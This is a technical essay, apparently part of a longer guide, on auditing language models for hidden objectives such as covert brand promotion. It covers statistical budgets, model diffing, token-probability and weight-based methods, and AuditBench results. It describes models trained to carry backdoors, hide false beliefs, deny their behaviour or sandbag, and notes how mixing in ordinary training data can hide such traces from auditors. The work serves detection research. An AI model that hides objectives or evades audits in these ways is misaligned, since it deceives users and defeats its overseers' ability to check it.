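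These figures come from code generated at a low temperature of 0.3, and a higher temperature would make repeats more varied. Evidence from brand recommendations is similar. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed three models' answers to 250 questions, with five runs each, and counted how many of 50 tracked brands each answer named. About 84% of the variance (on a logarithmic scale) was between combinations of model and question, rather than between repeated runs. However, the paper measured how many brands an answer named, not whether it named a particular brand such as brand A. Żatuchin is also affiliated with a company that sells a product based on the method, and the current version of the paper withdraws earlier results that came from synthetic data.

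In Żatuchin's data, rewording a question seems to add less than asking a different one. Across five wordings of one question about Valentine's gifts, differences between wordings were hard to distinguish from differences between runs, although 50 answers from one model are too few to be sure. The auditor should therefore not count several wordings of a question as separate topics.

Repeating a prompt still has some value. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), models listed uses for plastic bottles, and chance variation between replies to the same prompt made up 11% to 34% of the total variance.

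### Pairing the prompts

The auditor can remove much of the variation between prompts by sending the same ones to both models and subtracting the rates prompt by prompt. If brand A suits marathon runners better than walkers, both models will recommend it more often to the runners, and this cancels out. The part that remains is variation in the shift itself. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of such paired differences into a part from the questions and a part from sampling. For an audit with N prompts and R replies from each model to each prompt, the variance of the average gap is

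(V + W/R) / N

where V is the variance of the true shift from prompt to prompt, and W is the chance variation in a single pair of replies, one from each model. More repeats reduce only the second term. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which compared four models on 200 prompts with eight replies each, makes the same point. When the auditor uses a bootstrap to estimate the margin of error, all the replies to a prompt, from both models, should stay together in each resample. Otherwise the benefit of pairing disappears.

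### A worked budget

Suppose the reference recommends brand A in 10% of replies to half the prompts and in 50% of replies to the other half, for an average of 30%. The hidden objective adds 50 points on 12% of prompts of each kind and nothing on the rest, so the average rises to 36%. Then

V = 0.12 × 0.88 × 0.50² = 0.0264

and W, which is p(1 − p) averaged over the prompts for each model and then added, is 0.170 + 0.164 = 0.334. For 80% power at a 5% false-positive rate, the number of prompts must be

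N = 7.84 × (0.0264 + 0.334/R) / 0.06²

Suppose also that a prompt costs $1 to write and check, and that each reply costs 2 cents to obtain and grade.

| Replies per prompt from each model | Prompts | Replies per model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 785 | $816 |
| 5 | 203 | 1,015 | $244 |
| 10 | 130 | 1,300 | $182 |
| 18 | 98 | 1,764 | $169 |
| 50 | 72 | 3,600 | $216 |

The first row needs the fewest replies, and fewer than the 960 above because of the pairing. It is also the most expensive, since it needs so many prompts. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for the cheapest number of repeats, which for paired replies becomes

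R = √( (W / V) × (cost of a prompt / cost of a pair of replies) )

Here that is √(12.65 × 25), or about 18. If software wrote the prompts at 4 cents each, the same price as a pair of replies, the result would fall to between 3 and 4.

I would not choose 18, though, and neither should an auditor who is unsure how the shift is spread.

Sampling ten replies to each of 130 prompts costs only $13 more and covers a third more prompts, which helps if the objective affects fewer than expected. Using too few prompts is a much worse mistake than using too many, because with only 10 there is a 28% chance that the objective affects none of them, and no number of repeats would then reveal it.

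If the objective instead added 6 points to every prompt, V would be zero and repeats would be as good as new prompts, so about 785 replies per model would be enough however the auditor divided them. Auditors cannot know V in advance, but they can estimate it from a pilot with two or three replies per prompt, as Zhou and colleagues recommend for their own variance components. A small pilot may miss the few prompts with a large shift and give too low an estimate of V, so the auditor should use the result to add prompts if needed, but not to cut them.

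## Searching the text for an objective nobody has named

Testing 500 brands takes less than three times as many replies as testing one, but the auditor must first list them. A hidden objective might favour something not on the list, such as a lobby group, a point of view or a type of product. An auditor with no candidate to test has to read both models' replies and work out what differs, which researchers call model diffing. Thousands of pairs of replies are too many to compare by hand, so recent methods give most of the reading to another language model.

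### From paired replies to a hypothesis

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, describe a method that needs only black-box access:

1. The auditor sends the same varied prompts to both models and stores the replies in pairs. Kempf and colleagues used 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
2. A language model reads each pair and lists the differences, such as "Model A is more verbose".
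3. Software replaces the names of the two models with a neutral placeholder, computes an embedding of each description and groups those with similar meanings. The placeholder keeps "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" in the same group.
4. A language model condenses each group into one testable hypothesis. The software then restores the names and assigns the hypothesis to the model that most of the descriptions named. If that model accounts for less than 65% of them, it discards the group.
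5. A judge model tests each hypothesis on replies to 500 new prompts. For each pair, it picks the reply that fits the hypothesis better, or neither. It does not know which model the hypothesis is about, and the software shuffles the order of the replies.

Frequency and accuracy summarise the last step. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks one of the replies, and accuracy is the share of those picks that match the expected model. A hypothesis that doesn't distinguish the models should have an accuracy near 50%.

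### Why the test needs fresh replies

Suppose an auditor unknowingly compares a model with itself, using 20 pairs of replies. Suppose also that the auditor checks 100 unrelated features, such as which reply is longer, which is warmer, or which names a brand sooner. In each pair, every feature is equally likely to point to the target or the reference. Any one feature has a 2% chance of pointing to the target in at least 15 of the 20 pairs, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is 88%.

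If that feature is warmth, a p-value of 0.02 for the target being warmer is correct only if the auditor chose warmth before reading the replies. Otherwise, the auditor can test warmth on 20 new pairs. If the models don't differ in warmth, the target has only a 2% chance of being warmer in at least 15 of those pairs, compared with 62% if it is warmer in three pairs out of four on average.

This mistake is common in practice. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false, for existing methods that use a language model to search for patterns in another model's behaviour. The rate was often between 40% and 95%. They then used half of the queries for the search and half to test its results on new queries, correcting for the number of hypotheses. This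 lowered the rate to about their target of 10%, but yielded 36% fewer true discoveries for the same number of queries. They looked for patterns in one model rather than differences between two, but the statistical problem is the same.

### What the simple method found

Kempf and colleagues compared their method with a more technical one based on a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which people can label. A separate "reader" model processes both sets of replies, and the autoencoder method picks out features that are active more often for one set than for the other. It needs no access to the internals of the models being compared.

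They tried both methods on three pairs of models. Two pairs included a model organism, a model that researchers have trained to have a known hidden behaviour. One organism was Qwen fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and the other was Gemma fine-tuned to assume the user is a woman. The third pair was two releases of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives some of the simple method's findings.

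| Model | Difference from the other model in the pair | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, risky advice | Gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
| Qwen, risky advice | Gives much shorter replies | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemma, assumes a woman | Gives much shorter replies | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemma, assumes a woman | Makes up facts or gets them wrong | 26.5% | 72.0% |
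| Gemini, preview release | Uses more tables | 11.4% | 96.5% |

The Qwen result is a success, though the harmful advice appeared in only 17 of the 500 test pairs. An auditor who sorted the findings by frequency would have read about reply length first. Sorting by importance might not have helped either, because three language models rated how valuable each finding would be if true and gave the one about harmful advice an average of only 2.67 out of 5.

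Neither method found Gemma's hidden assumption. For the Gemini releases, both found changes that Google had not documented, and a direct count confirmed that the share of replies with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. Average accuracy was lower for these releases, at 63% for the simple method and 72% for the autoencoder, compared with more than 87% for the two model organisms. Kempf and colleagues suggest that differences between ordinary releases are subtler.

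Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate. The simple one described behaviour ("uses tables to present organized and structured information"), while the autoencoder tended to pick out symbols, here the characters that make up a table. A political slant is easier to recognise from a description of behaviour. A brand name is more like the symbols the autoencoder picks out, but an obscure brand may not have its own feature. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) can find differences in single words in context, but it needs token probabilities.

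### How brand A would fare

The simple method would probably miss the shift in the running example even if every prompt asked about running shoes. Suppose the language model notes every pair in which only one reply recommends brand A. As in the betting test, only the target recommends it in 25.2% of pairs, and only the reference in 19.2%. The target therefore accounts for

0.252 / (0.252 + 0.192) ≈ 57%

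of the descriptions, which is below the 65% threshold, so the software would usually discard the group. The target would have to recommend brand A about 44% of the time to pass. A brand that rose from 1% to 7% would pass easily, because the target would account for 88% of its descriptions.

An auditor looking for favouritism should therefore lower the threshold and let the test on new replies remove the false leads. The best score for ranking the results is

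frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1) = 0.444 × (2 × 0.568 − 1) ≈ 0.06

which is the gap between the two models' rates. Kempf and colleagues argue against relying on a combined score like this one, because a rare difference that always identifies the right model can get the same score as a common one that barely does. That is a reasonable objection if the aim is to describe two models. An auditor who wants to know how many recommendations have changed can use the combined score for ranking and look at its two parts afterwards.

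### Comparing replies one topic at a time

With 1,000 unrelated prompts, a difference confined to one topic produces only a few descriptions. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by sorting the prompts into groups with similar meanings and forming a separate hypothesis for each group. GPT-5 reads about 20 replies from each model and describes how they differ. A cheaper model then receives the description and one new reply at a time, with no label showing which model wrote it, and scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits each side. No prompt is used both to form a hypothesis and to test it. Writing and testing each hypothesis cost about 9 cents in model fees.

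They measure success by the AUC, the chance that a random reply from one model gets a higher score than a random reply from the other, with ties counting as half. A useless description has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

In their first experiment, they injected 36 personas into a Gemini model, one at a time, each with a hidden instruction, such as one to answer like a believer in Hinduism. The prompts asked whether the model would make various statements, and only prompts written for other personas counted. The method identified all 36 personas in all four runs, and on average 65% of the prompt groups revealed the injected persona.

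This injection is about as easy to detect as one can be, because the instruction applied to every reply and the prompts asked for opinions. Even so, Hinduism showed up in 86% of the other groups, support for gun rights in 46%, opposition to legal abortion in 42% and opposition to LGBTQ rights in 10%. Pope and colleagues think that the model was reluctant to express opposition to LGBTQ rights, whereas the views on guns and abortion appeared only when a prompt touched on related issues. A hidden political objective could easily appear only on related prompts too.

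They also examined models that other techniques had altered. In one, they had edited ten facts, changing one answer to Tirana, the capital of Albania. The method showed that the edited model kept bringing up the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, although its answers to a standard yes-or-no personality test had hardly changed. In another, researchers had tried to erase knowledge of Harry Potter. None of the 135 hypotheses from the persona prompts passed the test. With prompts that asked the model to complete sentences from Wikipedia, about 10 of 50 passed. These described vaguer and less accurate answers, and none mentioned Harry Potter. From these findings alone, an auditor would know that the two models differed, but not the purpose of the change.

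Small shifts are also a problem for this method. In the running example, even a judge that recognised recommendations of brand A perfectly would have an AUC of only 0.53. The weakest hypotheses that passed in the Harry Potter experiment had an AUC of about 0.57, with 400 replies per test.

### Agents that choose their own prompts

Both methods depend on prompts that someone chose in advance. Google DeepMind's interpretability team instead built agents, language models that write their own prompts and decide what to try next. An agent starts from one of 50 seed prompts, such as a request for a haiku. Over at most ten rounds, it can send new prompts to both models and get up to five replies per prompt from each. It then reports either one difference or none.

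To test the agents, the team gave one of two identical models a hidden instruction that applied only when a prompt met a certain condition. One instruction was to reply in French to prompts under 30 words. An agent reported that the model switched to French for prompts shorter than about 175 characters and received full marks. Another agent worked out that a model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks, though only 6 of the 50 seed prompts had any.

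According to Google DeepMind, the agents often solved these problems fully or in part, and they were better at identifying the behaviour than the condition that triggered it. They had more trouble when none of the seeds met that condition. In one case, the model used British spelling only in reply to prompts with spelling mistakes, but an agent reported that the model no longer called itself Gemini.

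These experiments also provide direct evidence that a reference model helps. The team repeated them with subtler behaviours, such as replies about 10% longer than usual, and with some agents that could query only the altered model. The agents with a reference almost always scored higher. In one case, the altered model used the wrong indentation in Python code. The agent with a reference noticed this, while the agent without one reported that the model always named dogs and cats in its stories Barnaby, which may well be a real quirk but was not one the team had injected.

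Agents can also report differences that do not exist. Google DeepMind found a low rate of false findings when both models were identical, but even a low rate per run adds up over 50 runs. Each agent also forms and tests its hypothesis in the same investigation, so it may give too much weight to its early impressions. The team expects separate agents for the two jobs to make fewer mistakes. Without that separation, an auditor should treat each report as a lead and run a directed test on new replies.

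### General prompts and narrow objectives

The agents also failed to find Gemma's assumption that the user is a woman. Like Kempf and colleagues, they found shorter and plainer replies instead. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model organism, which fine-tuning had damaged in ways that were easier to see than the intended behaviour. This is a fair defence of the agents, but an auditor could face the same problem, because a provider's fine-tuning could also have side effects that are more visible than its purpose. A careful provider might avoid such side effects, and *Diff Mining* (2026) mentions an argument that narrowly fine-tuned test models are unrealistically easy to detect.

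Kempf and colleagues investigated why they had missed the fine-tuned model's assumption that the user is a woman. A language model classified only 57 of their 1,000 prompts as likely to reveal it. They collected 200 replies to each of the 57 from both models. Fewer than 7% of the replies made the assumption, with no significant difference between the models. They then selected the 513 most suitable prompts from almost 20,000 and still found no difference. Yet the fine-tuned model made the assumption when they asked it questions like "What should I wear to a wedding?"

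A commercial objective could be just as hard to find. If 1 prompt in 100 asks about running shoes, a set of 1,000 prompts contains only about ten such prompts, too few for any method to produce a reliable hypothesis about a small shift.

More varied prompts help, but sometimes only in a form that outside auditors can't use. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country, and had an agent investigate each one without a reference model. The agent was allowed ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat, but 30.9% of the time when it was given transcripts from a fixed set of 106 scenarios, many of them about sabotage.

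The best tools used another model to write many different prompts, and they raised the success rate to between 52% and 58%. But they also wrote part of the model's reply for it or bypassed the chat format, which consumer services usually do not allow. Most of the improvement came from models trained on documents describing the behaviour. The gains were modest for models trained on examples of the behaviour, which seems the more natural way to inject a brand preference.

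### Asking who would gain

An auditor can choose better prompts than general ones by considering who would benefit from a biased answer, and on which questions.

| Who might gain | Questions to ask | Possible shift |
|---|---|---|
| The provider | Which assistant or cloud service to use, whether governments should regulate AI | More praise for its own products, more emphasis on the costs of regulation |
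| Advertisers and business partners | What to buy, where to book, which loan or insurance to choose | One company appears more often, or its rivals' drawbacks do |
| Owners and investors | News about their other companies, lawsuits and disputes | Milder descriptions or missing facts |
| A government with power over the provider | Its leaders, history, borders and critics | Refusals or official wording |

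Arbabi and Kerschbaum followed this logic in their panel audit when they asked Meta's assistant about Meta and DeepSeek's about China. The auditor should include questions where a beneficiary would gain from a rival's loss, since steering users away from a competitor can be as profitable as promotion. The prompts should be open questions that do not name the suspected beneficiary, so the auditor can see which names the model brings up.

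Suppose the auditor picks 20 topics and sends 100 prompts on each to both models, which takes 4,000 replies. At 100 prompts per topic, an ordinary 5% test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 19 points. But the auditor can use a looser rule at this stage and follow up any brand that the target recommends at least six more times than the reference does. If brand A rises from 30% to 36%, it meets this rule about half the time. A brand with an unchanged rate of 30% meets it about one time in five, so with one such brand in each topic, the search produces about four false leads.

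Each lead then needs a directed test with 1,920 new replies. The whole audit takes roughly 13,000 replies, compared with 38,400 for a full test of all 20 topics. But the two stages together find brand A only about 40% of the time, half as often as the full test.

A question on the right topic can also fail to reveal the hidden objective, as the one about wedding clothes shows. Auditors should therefore write questions that force the model to make the relevant choice, such as which shoe to buy, instead of relying only on old conversations that mention the topic.

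A list of likely beneficiaries will also miss secret deals, and an employee may have injected an objective that does not benefit the company. The auditor should therefore use the list to choose topics, then compare every name that appears in the replies. An unknown sponsor of running shoes could still be found this way, because its brand would appear in the same answers as brand A. An objective that affects only one county's election for judge, or one drug for a rare disease, would stay hidden unless someone happened to ask about it. The auditor should keep some of the budget for general prompts and agents, which have at least a small chance of finding a topic nobody thought to include.

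## What token probabilities and weights add

A reply contains only the sampled tokens. Token probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were, so an auditor can detect a bias toward brand A even in a reply that never mentions the brand. With the weights, the auditor can also examine the computations that produce those probabilities.

### The reward that a shift implies

Developers often fine-tune a model by giving each reply a score, the reward, and training the model to earn high scores. They usually add a penalty for moving far from the model they started with. If that starting model is the reference, the training maximises

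average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where x is the prompt, y is the reply, r is the reward, π is the target's distribution of replies and π_ref is the reference's. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, call the right-hand side π*. A little algebra turns the training goal into β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Training cannot change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. Taking logarithms gives

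r(x, y) = β × ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β × ln Z(x)

The auditor does not know Z(x), but it is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when the auditor compares two replies to that prompt. The reply with the higher log-ratio, the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, is therefore the one that training rewarded more. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common training method, relies on the same relation.

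Suppose the answer is a single token naming a brand of running shoe, and the probability of brand B falls from 30% to 27% as that of brand A rises.

| Answer | Reference | Target | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 0.30 | 0.36 | +0.18 |
| Brand B | 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| All other brands | 0.40 | 0.37 | −0.08 |

The implied reward for brand A exceeds that for brand B by

β × [ln(0.36/0.30) − ln(0.27/0.30)] ≈ 0.29β

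This does not mean that the provider penalised brand B. If the training had rewarded only brand A, every other brand's probability would have shrunk by the same factor, leaving brand B at 27.4% and making the gap 0.27β. The 0.27 matches the run-time steering example because a reward multiplies probabilities in the same way.

### When the implied reward misleads

The auditor can calculate a log-ratio for any two models, whether or not anyone trained the target with a reward. A hidden system prompt or a change in temperature also produces a log-ratio, and the formula then implies a reward that nobody gave. The implied reward therefore describes how the two models differ, but it is not evidence of how the difference arose.

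Even after reward training, the formula holds exactly only if training reached its optimum. Developers usually stop earlier, and many fine-tune on example replies without a reward. The auditor also does not know β, so they cannot distinguish a large reward with a strong penalty from a small reward with a weak one.

A bigger problem is that the reward covers everything the provider trained for. If the reference is the model before any chat training, the log-ratio reflects politeness, safety rules and reply length along with any preference for brand A. If the reference is another company's model, the log-ratio also reflects every difference in how the two companies trained their models.

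Very rare tokens can also have misleadingly large log-ratios. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, far above brand A's 0.18, although hardly any user will ever see it. An auditor looking for influence on users should therefore check how often the favoured token appears as well as how much its probability has changed.

### What exact probabilities save

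Exact probabilities remove the noise from sampling. In the worked budget, reading the probabilities directly makes W zero and leaves only V, the variation in the shift from prompt to prompt, so the audit needs only

N = 7.84 × 0.0264 / 0.06² ≈ 58 prompts

with one query to each model per prompt. At the same prices, this costs about $60, compared with $169 for the cheapest design based on sampled replies.

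Token probabilities let an auditor avoid sampling replies only when the answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option. A long reply can recommend brand A in too many ways for the auditor to add up all their probabilities. Multiple-choice questions may also fail to reveal an objective that affects answers to open questions. For open questions, the auditor still has to sample replies, but can then look at the probabilities at the point where each reply names a brand.

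### Ranking text by how much it surprises the reference

When the auditor has no brand in mind, token probabilities can help to pick out revealing text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, or roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. Perplexity differencing looks for text that the target finds easy to predict and the reference finds hard:

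1. The auditor takes about 10,000 three-token openings from ordinary web pages, code or other text.
2. The target continues each opening for up to 100 tokens. In one version, the user message is "Tell me anything" and the opening forms the start of the reply.
3. The auditor computes the perplexity of each continuation under both models and sorts the continuations by the difference.
4. A person or a language model reads the top of the list.

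The method's developers tested it on 76 model organisms with between 0.5 billion and 70 billion parameters. For the vast majority, the top 100 continuations included some that revealed the trained behaviour. Some of these models had backdoors, behaviours that should appear only after a secret trigger, and the method often recovered the behaviour without the trigger. A reference from an unrelated model family worked nearly as well as the model before fine-tuning, which helps outside auditors because they can usually get only an unrelated model.

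The method failed on the model trained to assume that its user is a woman, and so did the text-only methods. It would probably also miss the shift in the running example. Suppose a 50-token reply recommends brand A, and the two models assign the same probability to every other token. The reply's perplexity is then only 0.4% higher under the reference than under the target. That difference is too small to put the reply near the top of a list of 10,000, though a memorised slogan would rank much higher.

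### Looking at the whole vocabulary

*Diff Mining* runs both models on the same ordinary text, so the target does not need to generate anything. At each position, the auditor subtracts the reference's score for every possible next token from the target's. This difference is the log-ratio, apart from a constant at each position. The auditor lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position, then counts how often each token appears across all the lists. The recommended settings use the first 30 tokens of each of 1,000 texts, or 30,000 positions.

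Kocher and his co-authors tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B that researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score replies during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it is inappropriate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. The top tokens included "chocolate", "Kotlin" (a programming language featured in another of the beliefs) and several versions of "AI". The method found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The results depended on the text used. For example, Spanish and multilingual texts brought out words for colours, which matched a belief about replies in Spanish.

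Finding a token related to a belief is much easier than identifying the belief. One top token was "population", which matches a belief that reward models like to see a country's population in brackets. Someone with the list of beliefs can make that connection, but an auditor who saw only "population" could hardly guess it. This is less of a problem for detecting brand promotion, because the brand's name is most of what the auditor wants to know.

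The auditor could still miss a small preference. In the running example, brand A's score rises by only about 0.27, and it makes the list only if that is among the 100 largest rises in a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens. Fine-tuning probably changes many other scores by more than that. The auditor can make detection more likely by using texts about running shoes that stop just before a brand name. If the provider instead changed the probabilities at run time and left the weights unchanged, almost no other scores would change, so even a small increase for brand A would stand out.

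### Amplifying the difference

Another approach is to exaggerate the difference until it becomes obvious in the text. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposed this in 2025 for behaviours too rare for ordinary tests to catch. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, used a version called contrastive decoding diffing to recover what a model had learned in fine-tuning. At each step, the auditor draws the next token from a new distribution

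P(token) ∝ P_target(token) × [P_target(token) / P_reference(token)]^γ

where γ sets the amplification. If the log-ratio is an implied reward, this is the distribution that training would produce with a reward 1 + γ times as large. In the running example, γ = 1 raises brand A from 36% to 42%, γ = 5 raises it to 69%, and γ = 10 raises it to 89%, assuming the other brands keep the proportions in the table. A few dozen draws would then reveal the preference. Amplification enlarges harmless differences too, so the auditor still needs a directed test on ordinary replies.

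To avoid nonsense, Brzozowski and colleagues discarded any token less than a tenth as likely as the target's most likely token. They also bypassed the chat format and started from an empty prompt or a single word such as "The", so that the prompt would not suggest a topic. They tested models from four families, each fine-tuned on synthetic documents containing false facts about one of five subjects, such as cake baking or a drug approval. A language model read 50 outputs and described what the target had learned, and another graded the description from 1 to 5. A grade of 4 required at least two specific facts, such as exact names or numbers. With γ = 1, the average grade was at least 4 for 16 of the 20 models.

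The comparison with the reference model mattered far more for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model than for the small Gemma model. Without amplification, the average grade was 1.82 for Qwen and 3.71 for Gemma.

The outputs also repeatedly mentioned a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a cake researcher in one model's outputs and the chair of a drug committee in another's. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused her across subjects. An auditor could find a similar trace of how a provider made its training data before finding the hidden objective, and could easily mistake the trace for the objective.

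### What an API would have to reveal

None of these three methods needs the target's weights, but each needs more than a chat window.

| Method | Needed from the target | Needed from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity differencing | Probabilities of the tokens it writes, after an opening the auditor supplies | Probabilities of the same text |
| Diff Mining | Scores for the whole vocabulary at each position of a given text | The same, with the same tokenizer |
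| Contrastive decoding | Probabilities of all likely next tokens, after any text the auditor supplies | Probabilities of those tokens |

An API that returns only the top few probabilities could support perplexity differencing if it also lets the auditor write the start of the reply. It might partly support contrastive decoding, since that method ignores unlikely tokens. It would not support Diff Mining, because much of that method's effectiveness comes from tokens too unlikely to be among those returned. The need for a shared tokenizer is another obstacle, because competitors' models usually divide text into tokens differently.

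### Results on AuditBench

AuditBench, the set of 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues, allows a rough comparison between these methods and text-only auditing. Half the models learned their hidden behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations. All were then trained not to admit it. The investigator again has ten guesses in every row of the table.

| Method | Access | Success |
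|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Best prompting tool | Raw text completion, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Perplexity differencing | Token probabilities and a reference | 73% |
| Rank truncation | Weights before and after fine-tuning | 85–98% on document-trained models, 18–38% on conversation-trained models |

The last row comes from *SVD on weight differences for model auditing*. Rank truncation first subtracts each of the original model's weight matrices from its fine-tuned version. Singular value decomposition then splits each matrix of differences into simple components ordered by size, and the auditor keeps only the largest. The auditor hopes that this component carries the hidden behaviour and that the smaller ones carry the training to deny it. The auditor then asks the resulting model 15 questions that invite a confession. One model's answer changed from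 a bland one to a statement that it might be too agreeable with users who claimed certain professional affiliations, which was close to the truth.

This works only if the model can describe its own behaviour. Before they were trained to deny their behaviour, the document-trained models confessed to it 59% of the time and the conversation-trained models 10.5%, which is consistent with the gap in the results. Rank truncation did no better than chat on the conversation-trained models, which more closely resemble a model with a brand preference. The choice of investigator model may also have contributed to the high scores, since the rank-truncation experiment used GPT-5 and Sheshadri and colleagues used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

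*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that amplifying token probabilities matches rank truncation on AuditBench. The paper calls its amplification method black-box, but the method needs token probabilities, which a chat window does not provide. It also worked without the original model, using a model prompted to behave safely as the reference. This is useful for auditors who cannot get a clean reference, but a safety prompt seems unlikely to remove a preference for one brand of shoe, because such a preference is not obviously unsafe.

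### Reading a model's internal activity

Each layer of a model passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 random texts through models before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in activations at a middle layer. They translated this difference into tokens, and also added an enlarged copy of it to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about cakes answered unrelated requests with baking instructions.

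They gave these results to a GPT-5 agent that could also send a limited number of prompts to both models, and compared it with agents that saw only text. The test covered 33 model organisms.

| Agent | Prompts allowed | Found the broad objective | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Text only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

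This is a large advantage, but token probabilities can provide much of it. Brzozowski and colleagues ran the activation method on their 20 models and gave its output an average grade of 2.42. Contrastive decoding scored higher on 19 of the 20 and took 17 seconds per model instead of 48 minutes. *Diff Mining* also reports better results than activation differences. An auditor who has a good reference should therefore ask for full token probabilities before negotiating over the weights.

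Internal access helps much less without a reference model. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent five tools that examine only the target's activations. Average success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, but hardly changed on similar conversation-trained models. On models with the stronger training, the tools made the agent slightly worse on average, partly because noisy results can distract it from more useful questions.

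An auditor with access to the weights can also test for a suspected behaviour by training the target further. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) fine-tunes between 3% and 25% of a model's parameters on that behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour then shows it more readily than one that does not. This method distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen model, but it fails when too many parameters are trained, because any model can then learn the behaviour.

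### A reference built from several models

An outside auditor often has only a panel of other companies' models for comparison. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, use a panel to compare internal activations. They train one sparse autoencoder on the activations of four open models, producing a shared dictionary of 65,536 features called the atlas. For a new target model, they fit a linear map that predicts its activations from the atlas. They then train a second, smaller dictionary on what the map fails to predict, which is the activity that the panel does not share.

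The researchers injected three objectives, one at a time, into a Mistral model and a Qwen model. One objective was to promote Lunaria Mousse, a made-up dessert brand. They ranked the features in the second dictionary by how much more active they were in replies showing the objective than in control replies. A feature related to the injected objective ranked first in all six runs, three for each model. On Mistral, the best related feature ranked 9th with a method that compares two models directly and 12th with one that examines only the target model. Suppressing the top six features while the model wrote eliminated the promotion, which had appeared in every test reply.

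This is the closest experiment here to secret advertising, but it is weaker evidence of discovery than the perfect ranking suggests. Wu and Che already had prompts on which the target always promoted the brand, and they used the replies to find the feature. An auditor could have read "Lunaria Mousse" in those replies. The atlas is more useful for showing which internal mechanism causes a known behaviour. Like any panel, it also misses an objective that all its members share.

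Wu and Che also applied it to an unaltered Qwen model and found features for media restrictions during unrest and for law-and-order arguments. Suppressing these features cut Qwen's refusal rate on political prompts from 100% to 64%. All four panel models came from Western developers, and Wu and Che say a different panel might make the same features look normal.

### The 2025 auditing game

In the best-known test of how access affects detection, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models and to hide its aim of exploiting them. They then asked four teams to find that aim. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams succeeded. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result suggests that deeper access helps, but it does not show how much the weights alone contributed, because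 those teams could also search the training data, which a provider with something to hide would be least willing to share.

Later auditing games were harder. *Diff Mining* reports that auditors classified only one of five models correctly in a game about sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on certain tests. In *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*, auditors received two similar models and had to say which one had learned a hidden behaviour. Even with a matched reference, auditors in the language-model rounds needed hints about where the behaviour would appear.

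### Are the test models too easy?

The strongest objection to nearly all these results is that the researchers trained their test models crudely. A typical model organism is a finished chat model trained further on thousands of texts about a single subject. It learns to favour that subject even in unrelated text, and the auditing methods detect this leakage. A provider that trained in a hidden objective more carefully might leave no leakage to detect. The perplexity differencing paper draws this conclusion from its own method's success, and warns that leaky models could make auditors overconfident in the wrong tools.

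Minder and colleagues tested the explanation by replacing the part of the fine-tuned models' activations that carried the leakage with the corresponding part from the original model. Predictions of the fine-tuning texts got worse, as expected, but for two of the three models, predictions of ordinary text got better. This suggests that the leakage is a form of overfitting, in which the model has learned to predict the subject even where it does not belong.

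If so, mixing ordinary text into the training data should reduce the leakage, and it did. Adding one ordinary text for every ten about the subject made the traces much weaker. With equal amounts, the agents no longer reliably identified even the broad subject. For one of the three models, however, the mixing also made the model less likely to answer as if the false facts were true. Minder and colleagues found that broad chat training leaves little or no trace in the activation differences. If a provider added a few brand recommendations to its normal training data, the resulting model could therefore be much harder to catch than any of the 33 test models.

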